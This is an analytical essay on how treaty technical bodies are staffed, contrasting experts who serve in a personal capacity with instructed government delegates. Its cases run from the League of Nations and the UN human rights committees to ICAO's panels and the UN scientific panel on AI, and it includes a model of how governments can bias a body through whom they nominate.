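# Independent experts and instructed state representatives on treaty technical bodies

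## Two ways to fill a seat on a technical body

Many treaties depend on questions of fact that diplomats often lack the expertise to answer, such as whether a chemical is a lasting pollutant or where a continental shelf ends. Governments that sign such treaties often set up a technical body, a committee that studies the evidence and produces findings or recommendations. These usually go to a deciding body, a council or conference of governments, which accepts, changes or rejects them. A state or organisation, called the nominator, usually proposes each member of the technical body. Members' obligations to their nominators vary by treaty. Some members serve in a personal capacity, which means they give their own judgment and do not speak or vote for any government. Others are instructed representatives, who state the position of the government that sent them and vote accordingly.

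The League of Nations (1945), the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, distinguished two kinds of membership in an inventory of about forty of its own committees. On a committee of government representatives, the member was the country, and the person it sent took instructions from the government at home and could be replaced by it at any time. On the other committees, which were far more numerous, members sat "in an individual capacity" and did not answer to their own governments, which could neither instruct nor replace them.

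### The two forms in treaty text

The standard wording for the independent form appears in the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a UN treaty on rights such as free speech and fair trial. Article 28 sets up a Human Rights Committee of eighteen people who "shall be elected and shall serve in their personal capacity". Each state that has joined the treaty may nominate up to two of its own nationals, and the states elect the members by secret ballot. Before starting work, each member declares in open committee that they will act impartially and conscientiously.

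No government can recall a member. A seat falls vacant in mid-term only if the member dies, resigns or, in the unanimous opinion of the other members, has stopped doing the work. Article 35 of the Covenant provides for payment from UN resources, but according to *How Treaty Body members are nominated and elected*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights, members of the UN human rights treaty bodies receive only an allowance for attending meetings. Governments can still argue with the Committee from outside it. They report on their own conduct, the Committee comments, and they may reply in writing. The Covenant does not expressly ban instructions to members, so the ban has to be inferred from the words "personal capacity". Nor does it bar serving officials from the Committee.

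An ordinary conference of treaty parties illustrates the instructed form. *Rules of Procedure* (2014), published by the Secretariats of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, contains the rules for their conferences. At the conference of the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, each party sends a delegation with credentials from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. Each party has one vote, however many people it sends. If one of its delegates becomes president of the meeting, the party names somebody else to vote. If an officer of the conference resigns, the party that officer represented names the replacement. The seat therefore belongs to the state. The rules on delegations do not require delegates to obey instructions, but such a rule is hardly necessary because a government can replace its delegate.

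### The League's two commissions

Both forms already existed in 1920. The League of Nations' founding treaty provided for two permanent commissions. The League's Council, an executive body made up of governments, filled one with independent experts and the other with instructed state representatives.

The Permanent Mandates Commission examined how Britain, France and other "mandatory" powers governed territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire after the First World War. The League of Nations Council decided to select its members for their personal merits and to exclude anyone whose office made them dependent on their government. A New Zealand newspaper, the Dominion, reported the rules in *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1920), adding that members would receive a daily fee and that the League would pay their travel costs. The exclusion covered serving civil servants and military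 officers but not university professors. When the Commission reviewed a mandatory power's annual report, a representative of that power attended, answered questions and joined freely in the discussion. The representative then left, and the members alone drew up their observations as advice to the Council, which made the decisions.

Members of the Permanent Advisory Commission for Military, Naval and Air Questions, by contrast, represented their governments. Each state on the Council appointed a military, a naval and an air representative.

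Nationality still mattered on the Mandates Commission. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the Commission held that its members were appointed for their ability as colonial experts and that nationality played no part. At the same session it told the Council it could appoint a German, and in 1927 the Council added a tenth seat for that purpose. The agency expected the seat to go to Heinrich Schnee, a member of the German parliament who had governed German East Africa until the British occupation. A former governor knows a great deal about colonial administration, but he also has a national history that no rule about instructions can remove.

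Some later League bodies copied the ban on dependent office. The founding article of the Permanent Central Opium Board, an eight-member body set up under a 1925 drug treaty, repeated it word for word. At least one committee moved in the other direction. Members of the Committee on the Allocation of Expenses, which worked out each state's share of the League's budget, first sat as individuals, but the League later chose governments and let them send representatives. The League recorded the change without giving a reason. Governments might have wanted the seats for themselves because the committee dealt with their own bills.

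### Forms in between

Many bodies fit neither definition cleanly. One common mixture is the independent member whose government pays their expenses. Under the United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*, part of the law of the sea treaty, 21 geologists, geophysicists and hydrographers serve in their personal capacities and review the claims of coastal states to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Rule 11 of the Commission's *Rules of Procedure* (2001) forbids members to seek or receive instructions from any government, which is stricter than anything in the human rights covenant. Yet the state that nominated a member also covers that member's expenses during the Commission's work, so a government that loses interest in an expert or becomes impatient with one can use the funding as leverage.

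The "government-designated expert" is closer to the middle between an independent expert and an instructed state representative. The Stockholm Convention restricts long-lived toxic chemicals, and a review committee advises its conference of parties on which chemicals to add. Under the Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, governments designate 31 experts in chemical assessment or management, and the conference appoints them. These terms of reference contain neither the phrase "personal capacity" nor a ban on instructions. The Convention's current membership page, *POPRC Members*, still lists 31 "government-designated experts".

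The title "expert" covers people in very different positions. The UN Environment Programme's *List of Participants* (2007) includes both the head of the hazardous substances and waste department in Armenia's Ministry of Nature Protection and an Australian honorary professorial fellow in the history and philosophy of science. They sat as experts with the same rights. The Armenian member would return to a ministry that might have to carry out the committee's recommendations, and the Mandates Commission's rule would have barred her from membership.

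The League tried other combinations of the two methods. For its Committee for Communications and Transit, the Assembly of all members picked the countries, and the Council then appointed one national of each in agreement with that person's government. For a committee on aid to destitute foreigners, the Council picked the countries and each government appointed its own expert. State delegates who must have a technical background, like the officers on the military commission, are the closest of these to instructed representatives. The officers used their professional knowledge on behalf of the states that sent them.

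The table compares eight bodies. One is the Air Navigation Commission of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. States nominate the commission's members, but the members act independently.

| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | Who pays | Instructions barred? | Does the output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | States parties | States parties, by secret ballot | United Nations | By implication ("personal capacity") | No; states may reply |
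| Permanent Mandates Commission | — | League Council | League | By implication; holders of dependent office excluded | No; advice to the Council |
| Permanent Central Opium Board | States parties | League Council, with some non-member states | — | By implication; holders of dependent office excluded | It could take some decisions itself |
| Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf | States parties | States parties, by two-thirds majority | Nominating state | Yes, expressly | Not by itself; limits that a state sets on the basis of its recommendations are final |
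| ICAO Air Navigation Commission | Member states | ICAO Council | — | Members "act independently" | No; the Council adopts the standards |
| Stockholm review committee | Governments | Conference of the parties | Travel support for members from poorer countries | No express bar | No; recommendations to the conference |
| League military commission | States on the Council | The same states | — | No; members represent governments | No; advice to the Council |
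| Basel conference of the parties | Each party | Each party | — | No; delegates represent governments | It is the deciding body |

A firmer ban on instructions does not necessarily come with better funding. The continental shelf commission has the firmest ban but the weakest funding arrangement. The Stockholm committee has no ban, but its members from poorer countries do not depend on their own ministries for airfare.

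### Agents, trustees and a test

Political scientists distinguish between agents and trustees. An agent carries out the wishes of a principal, who can give orders, check the work and dismiss the agent. A trustee is chosen for their own judgment, an arrangement that only makes sense if those who chose the trustee then leave that judgment alone. An instructed representative is an agent of one government, while an expert serving in a personal capacity is meant to be a trustee for all the parties together.

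A government would give up control in this way mainly because an agent's finding persuades nobody. Suppose a delegate from a country that exports a certain pesticide votes against restricting it. If everyone knows the delegate had orders, the other parties can learn something about the country's trade from the vote, but nothing about the pesticide. They can learn about the pesticide from a trustee's vote. The risk for the government is that the trustee it nominated may one day find against it.

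These terms describe a legal position, and members' behaviour can depart from it in both directions. An official who sits as an independent expert may still think about the minister who decides on promotions. An instructed delegate whose government has no view on a point of toxicology may be free to report what the data show. The treaty's wording therefore cannot settle whether a member's judgment stays technical. A more direct test is whether the same person would reach the same finding, on the same evidence, if their government wanted the opposite. The more confidently one can answer yes, the more insulated that member is.

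Nobody can directly test whether a member judges independently of their government. Agreement between the two proves little, because the same evidence may have convinced both. Better evidence comes from comparing how a member treats their own state's case with how they treat similar cases from other states, or from looking for members who found against their own governments when they were likely to suffer for it.

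The test also misses one kind of influence. A government can nominate someone who already sincerely holds the view it wants. That person passes the test because they would report the same finding whatever the government wanted, but the government still gets the finding it was after. Only the way governments choose members can guard against this.

### Three things that look like insulation

Expertise is the quality most easily confused with independence. A naval officer on the League of Nations' military commission could know more than anyone else on it and still have orders from his government about what to conclude.

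A member under no pressure from anyone can still fail to be impartial between states, by treating one country's case differently from another's out of patriotism or old friendship. The continental shelf commission first examines each claim in a group of seven, which nationals of the claiming state may not join. This rule removes the most obvious temptation to favour one's own country, but it does not stop a government from pressuring its national over a rival's claim.

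The Stockholm Convention also has detailed rules on private interests. Under its *Rules of procedure for preventing and dealing with conflicts of interest*, which the parties adopted in 2005 and later revised, experts fill in a form about patents, shares and any job or consultancy in the past four years with a company that has a stake in the matter. The preamble refers to an atmosphere free of direct or indirect pressures, but the conflicts the rules define are between the expert, or the expert's employer, and commercial entities. Experts give the form to their own government, which passes it on. The last question is open and covers anything else that could affect the expert's objectivity or independence, so a ministry official with orders from the minister ought to mention them there. But the form does not name government instructions as a conflict, and the official would have to disclose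 them through the same government that gave them.

### Compute thresholds

A treaty that limited the training of AI models would face the same choice about who sits on its technical body. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies or training is banned. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe it as a first filter for risky models, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to mark models with "systemic risk", and the treaty proposals they reviewed start regulating at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because better training algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that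 the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the European threshold, and be just as capable. The threshold would also have to halve every year to keep catching such models, which is why many proposals call for periodic revision. How fast algorithms are improving is a technical question, but governments will have a preference about the answer because it also decides which countries' developers come under the rule next.

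## How governments choose the independent experts

A government that may not give an expert orders can still choose which expert to send. The ten UN human rights treaty bodies are committees of elected experts that monitor the UN human rights treaties. States control almost every step of choosing their members, from the first search at home to the decision whether to renominate a sitting member.

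### From the national search to the ballot

The national search for candidates is the part of the process that international rules regulate least. Candidates must have expertise in human rights, but each state decides how to find them. Britain advertises the position in major newspapers, according to Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, political scientist Valentina Carraro's summary of her own research. Other countries disclose much less about their methods, and some of their nominees have close ties to the government.

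Government representatives described how they choose candidates at an event held by Amnesty International and TB-Net, a network of non-governmental organisations. Many states spend one to two years planning the selection of a candidate, according to OMCT's *Summary report TB-Net Amnesty International event on treaty body elections*. A ministry that starts late has little time to advertise and will probably turn to people it already knows. Most of the states at the event said a diverse membership was important, but few had specific criteria for achieving it. Some said the hours the work demands put off experts with families to look after.

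The formal nomination period begins at least four months before the election. The UN human rights office then collects the candidates' CVs in a set format, translates them and circulates the list to the states' diplomatic missions. As ISHR describes them, none of these steps includes an assessment of the candidates, so even a nominee whom no other state would have picked goes onto the ballot.

States then campaign for their candidates and trade votes, so expertise is not the main thing that decides the result. *The influence of politics*, a chapter by Zyberi and Salama written from the practitioner's side, cites an earlier study by Carraro for this finding. In a typical trade, one government promises to vote for another's candidate for a human rights committee, regardless of the candidate's merits, in return for support for its own candidate for some other UN post. The ballot is secret, so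 neither side can check that the other kept its word, but governments that meet at dozens of elections have reason to keep their promises.

The Human Rights Committee election of 15 June 2026 shows how narrow the final choice can be. Sixteen candidates stood for nine seats. According to *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* (2026), published before the vote by GQUAL, a campaign for more women on international bodies, six candidates came from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from Eastern Europe, and one each from the Asia-Pacific and Western groups. A government that wanted a new member from either of the last two groups therefore had only one candidate from that group to consider.

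GQUAL also calculated that the Committee could reach parity between men and women only if the states elected all seven women among the sixteen candidates. Women held six of the eighteen seats, and four of those six were about to leave. The choice of candidates also limits qualities that are harder to count, such as independence. If only a few of the sixteen nominees are truly independent of their governments, the states cannot fill nine seats with independent people, however conscientiously they vote.

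Azerbaijan's nominee, Fuad Zarbiyev, came first. He is a professor of international law in Geneva and won 131 votes in the first round, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, which cited the country's foreign ministry. His nomination shows that a state may choose an academic who works abroad. The number of votes is poor evidence of any candidate's independence, because it depends on the nominating state's diplomatic influence as well as the candidate's merits.

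To give governments more information before they vote, civil society groups have worked with the UN human rights office since about 2020 to arrange informal public hearings where candidates answer questions from states and others. Three groups, including GQUAL, held one online on 12 May 2026. Nine of the sixteen candidates took part, and the topics included members' independence. Attendance is voluntary, and a government that has already traded its vote has little reason to consider the answers. GATE's *Civil society input on the future of human rights treaty bodies* (2026) lists the nomination of members and their independence as two of its four areas for reform.

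A government regains control over its nominee when the nominee seeks re-election. Members of the Human Rights Committee serve for four years, and the Covenant allows them to stand again only if they are renominated. A member who hopes for another term therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the one government that can nominate them. That government also knows far more about the member than it did at the first nomination, because it has watched four years of their work. Members of other committees can also be re-elected. When states filled nine seats on the UN's disability committee in 2026, they gave one sitting member, Muhannad Al-Azzeh of Jordan, a second term and elected eight newcomers, according to the International Disability Alliance's *CRPD and human rights treaty bodies*.

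### Why the right person needs no instructions

Suppose the experts a government could nominate sincerely disagree on some question. Their views, scored by how favourable they are to the government, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The government finds n candidates, learns what each of them thinks, and nominates the one with the most favourable view, without ever telling the nominee what to say.

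The expected result follows in three steps. The chance that one candidate's view lies below some value x is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x. The chance that all n candidates lie below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself n times, or Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the most favourable view, n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The average of x over that density is the expected shift:

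E(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

For two candidates the integral comes to 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger fields a computer can evaluate it.

| Candidates considered | Expected shift, in standard deviations | Share of experts less favourable than a nominee at that point | Expected shift if the government judges views poorly (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71% | 0.28 |
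| 3 | 0.85 | 80% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 97% | 0.93 |

A government can get most of the gain from selection without a long search. Choosing from five candidates instead of one moves the nominee by 1.16 standard deviations, while choosing from ten instead of five adds only another 0.38.

Under the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria, a chemical counts as persistent if its half-life in soil is longer than six months, or about 180 days. Suppose experts' honest estimates for one pesticide have a mean of 200 days and a standard deviation of 40, so most of them would call it persistent. A country that exports the pesticide wants a low estimate, so it interviews five experts and nominates the one with the lowest. On average, that estimate is 200 − 1.16 × 40, or about 154 days. If the country interviews ten experts, the average is about 138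 days. In either case, the nominee could honestly tell the committee that they estimate the half-life to be too short to meet the criterion.

The test of insulation does not identify a nominee who sincerely shares the government's views, and protections after appointment do not help either. A ban on instructions has no effect because the government does not need to give any. Recusal requires members to withdraw only from cases in which they have an interest, so the expert can judge every other case with the same leaning.

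The model assumes that the government knows each candidate's true views. The last column of the table relaxes this assumption. If the government's impression of each candidate correlates with the candidate's true view at 0.5, the expected shift is half as large. A government therefore gains most by choosing someone whose opinions it has had years to observe, such as one of its own officials or advisers. Re-election helps in the same way, because the government can judge a member's views from their first-term record. If the member proves less favourable than expected, the government can choose someone else.

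Zyberi and Salama report Carraro's finding that states also like to nominate experts who will raise the state's standing in the UN human rights system. A weak or obviously partisan nominee lowers it. If a government gives equal weight to a candidate's views and professional reputation, and the two are unrelated, the expected shift in views falls by about 29 per cent, to 0.82 standard deviations when it chooses among five candidates and 1.09 among ten.

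The effect on a whole committee depends on whether the nominating governments want the same thing. On a committee of eighteen, a single state that picks the candidate it likes best out of five moves the average view by 1.16 divided by 18, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which hardly matters. If half the states lean one way and half the other, the shifts cancel in the average but leave the committee split into two camps more than two standard deviations apart. If all eighteen governments lean the same way, the average moves by the full 1.16 standard deviations. Disputes about a particular pesticide probably resemble the first or second case, since few states export it and others want it controlled. The third case is more likely in human rights monitoring, because the committee reviews every state that elects it, and many of those states would like a gentle reviewer.

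### Officials and academics on the treaty bodies

The most direct evidence of whom states choose is a count of members' jobs that the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute for humanitarian law and human rights, reported in 2018. Of the 172 treaty body members, 55 (32 per cent) were affiliated to their state's executive, the branch of government that runs ministries and embassies. Every term then running has since ended, although some of those members may have been re-elected, so the figure is better evidence of how states nominate than of who sits on the committees in 2026.

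A member with a government post may judge independently, and the count contains no evidence that any of the 55 took orders. The other 117 were not necessarily free of government influence. A ministry that wants a particular view can nominate an academic who already holds it, and that nominee would be counted as an outsider. Affiliation measures how exposed members are to later pressure, but it is a weak measure of whether governments chose them for their opinions, because a CV does not show this.

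In *Electing the Experts*, Carraro (2019) used an original survey and 40 semi-structured interviews with people involved to study the formal rules and informal dealings that lead to an appointment, and to assess the expertise and independence of the resulting committees. She judged the overall level of independent expertise to be surprisingly high given how political the elections are. She explains this by arguing that researchers should look at each committee as a group, because the group may keep some independence from the states that elected it even when particular members do not.

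Carraro points to the committees' practice of adopting texts by consensus, which means that a member with a slanted proposal has to persuade colleagues from many other countries, and usually fails. Her example is Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador on the Human Rights Committee. In October 2018, as the Committee adopted a general comment (its official reading of a treaty article) on the right to life, Fathalla made anti-abortion statements that contradicted part of the text. Carraro thinks his colleagues had probably kept a minority view out of the document to reach agreement, but she infers this from the outcome and offers no record of the negotiation.

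The study deserves weight because it covers what documents miss, such as vote trading and members' private reputations. Its main finding, however, is only that most of the people involved considered the committees' expertise and independence satisfactory. People who work with a committee know it well, but many also have a stake in its reputation. They might not notice a leaning that most members share, because nobody around them would think differently.

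The same limit applies to consensus as a filter for bias. In the model's first case, one member of eighteen is skewed, and the other seventeen can reject a slanted proposal. But if most governments have selected for the same leaning, the members can easily agree on a text that reflects it. Carraro's findings are therefore good evidence that the treaty bodies can absorb a few partisan appointments, but much weaker evidence that they can withstand a preference most nominating states share.

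Members can damage a committee's credibility even when their proposals fail. Carraro found that visible differences in members' expertise and independence hurt the credibility of the treaty bodies as a whole, because people expect them to be technical and apolitical. Those involved regard academics as more objective than members with closer ties to government. In the Fathalla case, the scholar Nina Reiners warned that members who cast doubt on their own committee's decisions risk damaging its credibility. An obvious partisan may therefore weaken the committee's authority even after losing the argument inside it, which could suit a government that expects the committee to criticize it.

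### The UN panel on AI

In 2025 and 2026 the United Nations tried a different way of choosing experts for its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, giving governments a much smaller part. The General Assembly set up the panel by consensus in August 2025. The panel's forty members write an annual assessment of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It is not a treaty body and cannot make rules, but its members serve in a personal capacity.

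The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Three UN organisations reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the education and science agency UNESCO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a single list of forty names. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, he called the review independent. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions, sexes and levels of development, with "due consideration" for candidates whom states had nominated. No more than two members could share a nationality.

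Governments could still recommend candidates, but they could no longer fill a seat by themselves, because the Secretary-General could pass over anyone they recommended. They also had much less reason to trade votes, since the Assembly voted on a single list instead of choosing between candidates.

In the model above, a larger field gives the person choosing more power to bias the selection. Someone who picked 40 people out of 2,600 purely for their views could assemble a group whose average lay about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, much further than a ministry could get with ten candidates. A large field is therefore not enough to prevent bias, which depends on who chooses and what criteria they use. The Secretary-General represents no country and needed a list that most of the Assembly would accept, so he had less reason than a ministry to favour one national position. He could still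 have had preferences about AI, and these could have influenced all forty appointments, whereas the preferences of forty governments would partly cancel out.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all forty panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). She spoke about sovereignty and economic competition and did not call any member unfit. Better selection of members could hardly have answered her objection, because she opposed the panel's existence.

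Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. He said that, on the information available to Ukraine, this person had close links with several Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Government service can be hard to define, since an executive of a state-owned bank is not a civil servant but may depend on the state as heavily as any official does. Another drawback of the process was that states voted on the whole list of forty names, so Ukraine abstained because it could not reject only one of them.

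Governments had already argued about their role while negotiating the panel's founding resolution. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating the panel's experts and a light link to the panel for giving administrative and governance guidance. Richer states firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

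AI researchers and companies are concentrated in a few wealthy countries, so choosing experts on professional reputation alone would tend to favour those countries. Nomination by governments is one way for other countries to secure places, but it also lets governments choose people for their opinions as well as their nationality. The eventual procedure addressed part of the first concern by making geography and development explicit criteria, and most of the second by leaving the list to the Secretary-General.

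Governments agreed much more readily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Oweke counts four of the forty members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names two company researchers on the panel, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The UN does not pay members, according to its *Open Call for Candidates*, so they need other income. Members employed by technology companies are formally independent but depend financially on an interested party, much like the continental shelf experts whose governments cover their expenses.

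The panel itself also received money from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, according to its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or declarations of members' interests, but they said this was not evidence of capture. They also noted that the report gave the most space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members work on. Unless the panel explains how it chose its topics, they argued, readers cannot tell whether this emphasis reflects considered judgement or just the panel's membership. They did not doubt those members' integrity, and a selection effect can occur even when every member acts with integrity.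 Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she is well informed about it but not a detached critic.

In September 2026 the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The UN generally responds to such concerns by pointing to disclosure, since its published rules require members to declare every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the declarations were assessed before nomination and that mitigation, including recusal, was agreed where necessary. Both accounts can be true, because a conflict that officials know about and manage is still a conflict. Outsiders can judge how well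 officials manage conflicts only if they can see the declarations.

The panel's method removed national nominators' control over seats, which is the easiest way to select experts by opinion. Governments may have accepted this partly because the panel summarises research and its reports don't oblige any country to act. States would have more reason to keep control of nominations for a body whose findings led to binding limits on them.

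### The case for people from government

One could also argue that government experience is useful. On many technical subjects, the people who run the inspections, license the products or hold the data know the most. The Armenian official on the Stockholm review committee would have known from daily work what happens when a ministry tries to keep a banned chemical off the market, which a laboratory scientist may never have needed to learn. In a small country, the state may employ nearly everyone with the relevant training. A strict bar on officials would disadvantage such countries more than large ones with many universities, and could leave a committee full of academics from wealthy states.

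The objection is right about expertise, and the designers of the AI panel accepted at least part of it. Members come from government and international organisations as well as from universities, companies and civil society, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter design, with experts who have no direct ties to government or industry. But it also allowed up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group, presumably because some knowledge of AI is hard to find outside the companies that build it.

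Experts can have government experience without currently holding a government post. A retired regulator has the same knowledge as a serving one and no longer needs a promotion. The League of Nations made roughly this distinction for its Mandates Commission. Excluding serving officials reduces pressure on members after they take their seats, but it does little to stop governments from selecting people whose views they can predict. Former officials may be the most predictable candidates, since their ministry already knows their opinions.

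Serving officials can also contribute without holding a seat. A pollutants committee could question a ministry regulator and then draw up its findings alone, as the Mandates Commission did after questioning the governing powers' representatives. This takes time, and an official who appears as a witness may be more guarded than one who works beside the members for years. But the committee gets the official's knowledge without giving the official's government a part in the findings.

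Where officials sit as members, how a state selects them matters more than the fact that they are officials. In the model, a ministry choosing freely among ten candidates has an expected gain of 1.54 standard deviations. The gain falls to 0.85 if the ministry must choose from a shortlist of three drawn up by an independent national panel of scientists on professional merit, without regard to opinion. If the panel also makes the final choice, still ignoring opinions, the gain falls to zero. British-style open advertisement widens the field, but it reduces the government's influence only if someone else then chooses.

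## The ICAO Air Navigation Commission and its panels

After choosing an expert, a government usually helps that person prepare for meetings. Colleagues at home supply test data, comment on drafts and explain what the country's airlines and manufacturers can manage. An independent expert needs much of this help, but enough of it can make the expert a government delegate in practice. The problem is especially easy to see in civil aviation because ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, tells the members of its expert panels to give their own opinions, and the United States has published the procedures that its own panel members follow.

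### From panel to annex

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, has nineteen technical annexes on subjects such as pilot licensing and airport radio equipment. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, is responsible for seventeen of them. Most proposals to change the annexes start in a panel, a group of specialists in one subject. The Commission then reviews each proposal before ICAO writes to governments for comments and again after they reply, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers.

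| Stage | Who takes part | In what capacity | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Experts nominated by states and industry organisations | Personal | Draft the proposal |
| Commission, preliminary review | Nineteen commissioners, with observers from states and industry | Commissioners act independently; observers do not | Examine the draft before consultation |
| Consultation | Member states and international organisations | As governments and organisations | Comment in writing |
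| Commission, final review | The same commissioners and observers | As before | Consider the comments and make a recommendation to the Council |
| Council | 36 states, rising to 40 | As governments | Adopt, change or reject the standard |
| After adoption | All 193 member states | As governments | Apply the standard or report a difference |

Article 90 of the Convention requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt a standard, which means 24 votes on a Council of 36 and 27 on a Council of 40. The standard then takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of all member states (97 of the 193) register their disapproval. Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not comply may depart from the standard, but it must tell ICAO how its practice differs. For an amendment to an existing standard, it must do this within sixty days of adoption.

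The right to file a difference should reduce the pressure on experts, because a government that loses the argument in a panel can still decline to follow the result. A country can use this right to keep its own rules on pilots' medical checks with little difficulty. It gains much less by using it to keep its own landing equipment, because foreign aircraft carry receivers built to the international standard. Governments therefore have the most reason to influence their experts when a standard determines which equipment everyone will buy.

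### The commissioners

Under Article 56 of the Convention, states nominate commissioners and the Council appoints them. Commissioners must have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics", but the article does not promise that they will be independent or ban instructions to them. ICAO promises independence in its public description of the Commission, which says that commissioners represent no state or region.

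Commissioners, however, are likely to depend on their nominating governments for a salary. Article 63 makes each state responsible for the pay and expenses of its nominees on ICAO's commissions, and sitting on the Commission is close to a full-time job. The Commission normally holds three nine-week sessions a year, each including a three-week recess, and the Council appoints commissioners for three years. The continental shelf experts described earlier, by contrast, rely on their nominating governments for expenses.

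Seventeen of the nineteen commissioners on ICAO's list for October 2026 each had a single nominating state. Eight European countries, including Portugal, Switzerland and Croatia, jointly nominated one commissioner, and seven Nordic and Baltic countries jointly nominated another. A commissioner with eight nominating states is probably harder to direct, since eight ministries would first have to agree on what they wanted.

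Governments and industry groups can also send observers to the Commission. Perks (2025), writing in *IFATCA's contribution to ICAO* as the controllers' federation's representative on one of the panels, explains that permanent observers do not serve in an independent capacity, whether a state or an industry body nominated them. Only the commissioners have that responsibility. The arrangement is also useful because a state with an observer in the room has less need to use a commissioner as its spokesperson.

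The Commission will soon grow from nineteen to twenty-one members. The amendment to Article 56 that makes this change, signed in October 2016, came into force on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it. A parallel amendment enlarged the Council. In ICAO's announcement, Council President Toshiyuki Onuma welcomed "broader representation of States and their priorities" on both bodies. Taken literally, this contradicts ICAO's statement that commissioners represent no state.

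The remark is limited evidence, because Onuma was speaking about the Council and the Commission in the same sentence, and states do represent their own priorities on the Council. There is also a practical case for more commissioners, since Perks describes the range of material before the existing nineteen as enormous. Still, if commissioners ignored their nominators' interests, extra seats would add expertise and working hours without giving any state's priorities more weight. The president of the Council, which appoints the commissioners, evidently expected the seats to do more than that. The Council had not yet filled the two new seats when ICAO drew up its October list.

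### Two sets of rules for one panel member

ICAO publishes the rules for panels, which are separate from those for commissioners, in *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* (sixth edition, 2024). Under the 2014 text, panel members were to give their professional opinions and not present state policy. Nominators had to pay for their members and could ask for a member's replacement. The central rule appears to have survived the revision. In November 2025, Perks quoted it as current, writing that members take part "in their personal, expert capacity" and do not represent their nominators.

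An American panel member may also work under US rules. The US aviation regulator's Order 1240.16 (FAA, 2023) sets out how its employees should take part in ICAO panels.

| | ICAO's directives for panels | FAA Order 1240.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Member's role | Expert in a personal capacity | Expert who also leads the "U.S. delegation" |
| Views at the meeting | Professional opinion, not state policy | Papers that establish the US position need clearance from other agencies |
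| Costs | The nominator pays | The FAA office that nominated the member pays |
| Replacement | The nominator may ask for it | The same office nominates a successor if an FAA member is reassigned or cannot continue |

Clearance goes through the Interagency Group on International Aviation, which the US government set up in 1960 so that its departments could agree on aviation policy. The group also approves the member's nomination. Before a panel meeting, the member lists American goals, meets with other officials and sometimes with industry, and discusses difficult issues with other countries. The member then writes the US positions that need clearance and resolves other agencies' comments on them. Advisers may accompany the member, but only the member can vote.

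Under the order, the panel member also asks the American commissioner in advance what ICAO expects, meets the commissioner on arrival in Montreal, and briefs the commissioner or the US mission before leaving. Afterwards the member follows what the Commission and the Council do with the panel's work.

These contacts could weaken the Commission's review. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal slanted towards one country has a one in five chance of passing a panel and a one in five chance of passing the Commission. If the two reviews are independent, it has a one in 25 chance of passing both. If commissioners simply adopted the views of their own countries' panel members, the Commission would reject almost nothing that the panel had passed, and the chance would be closer to one in five. One American commissioner out of nineteen cannot produce that result, but it becomes more likely if many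 of the countries with commissioners prepare in the same way.

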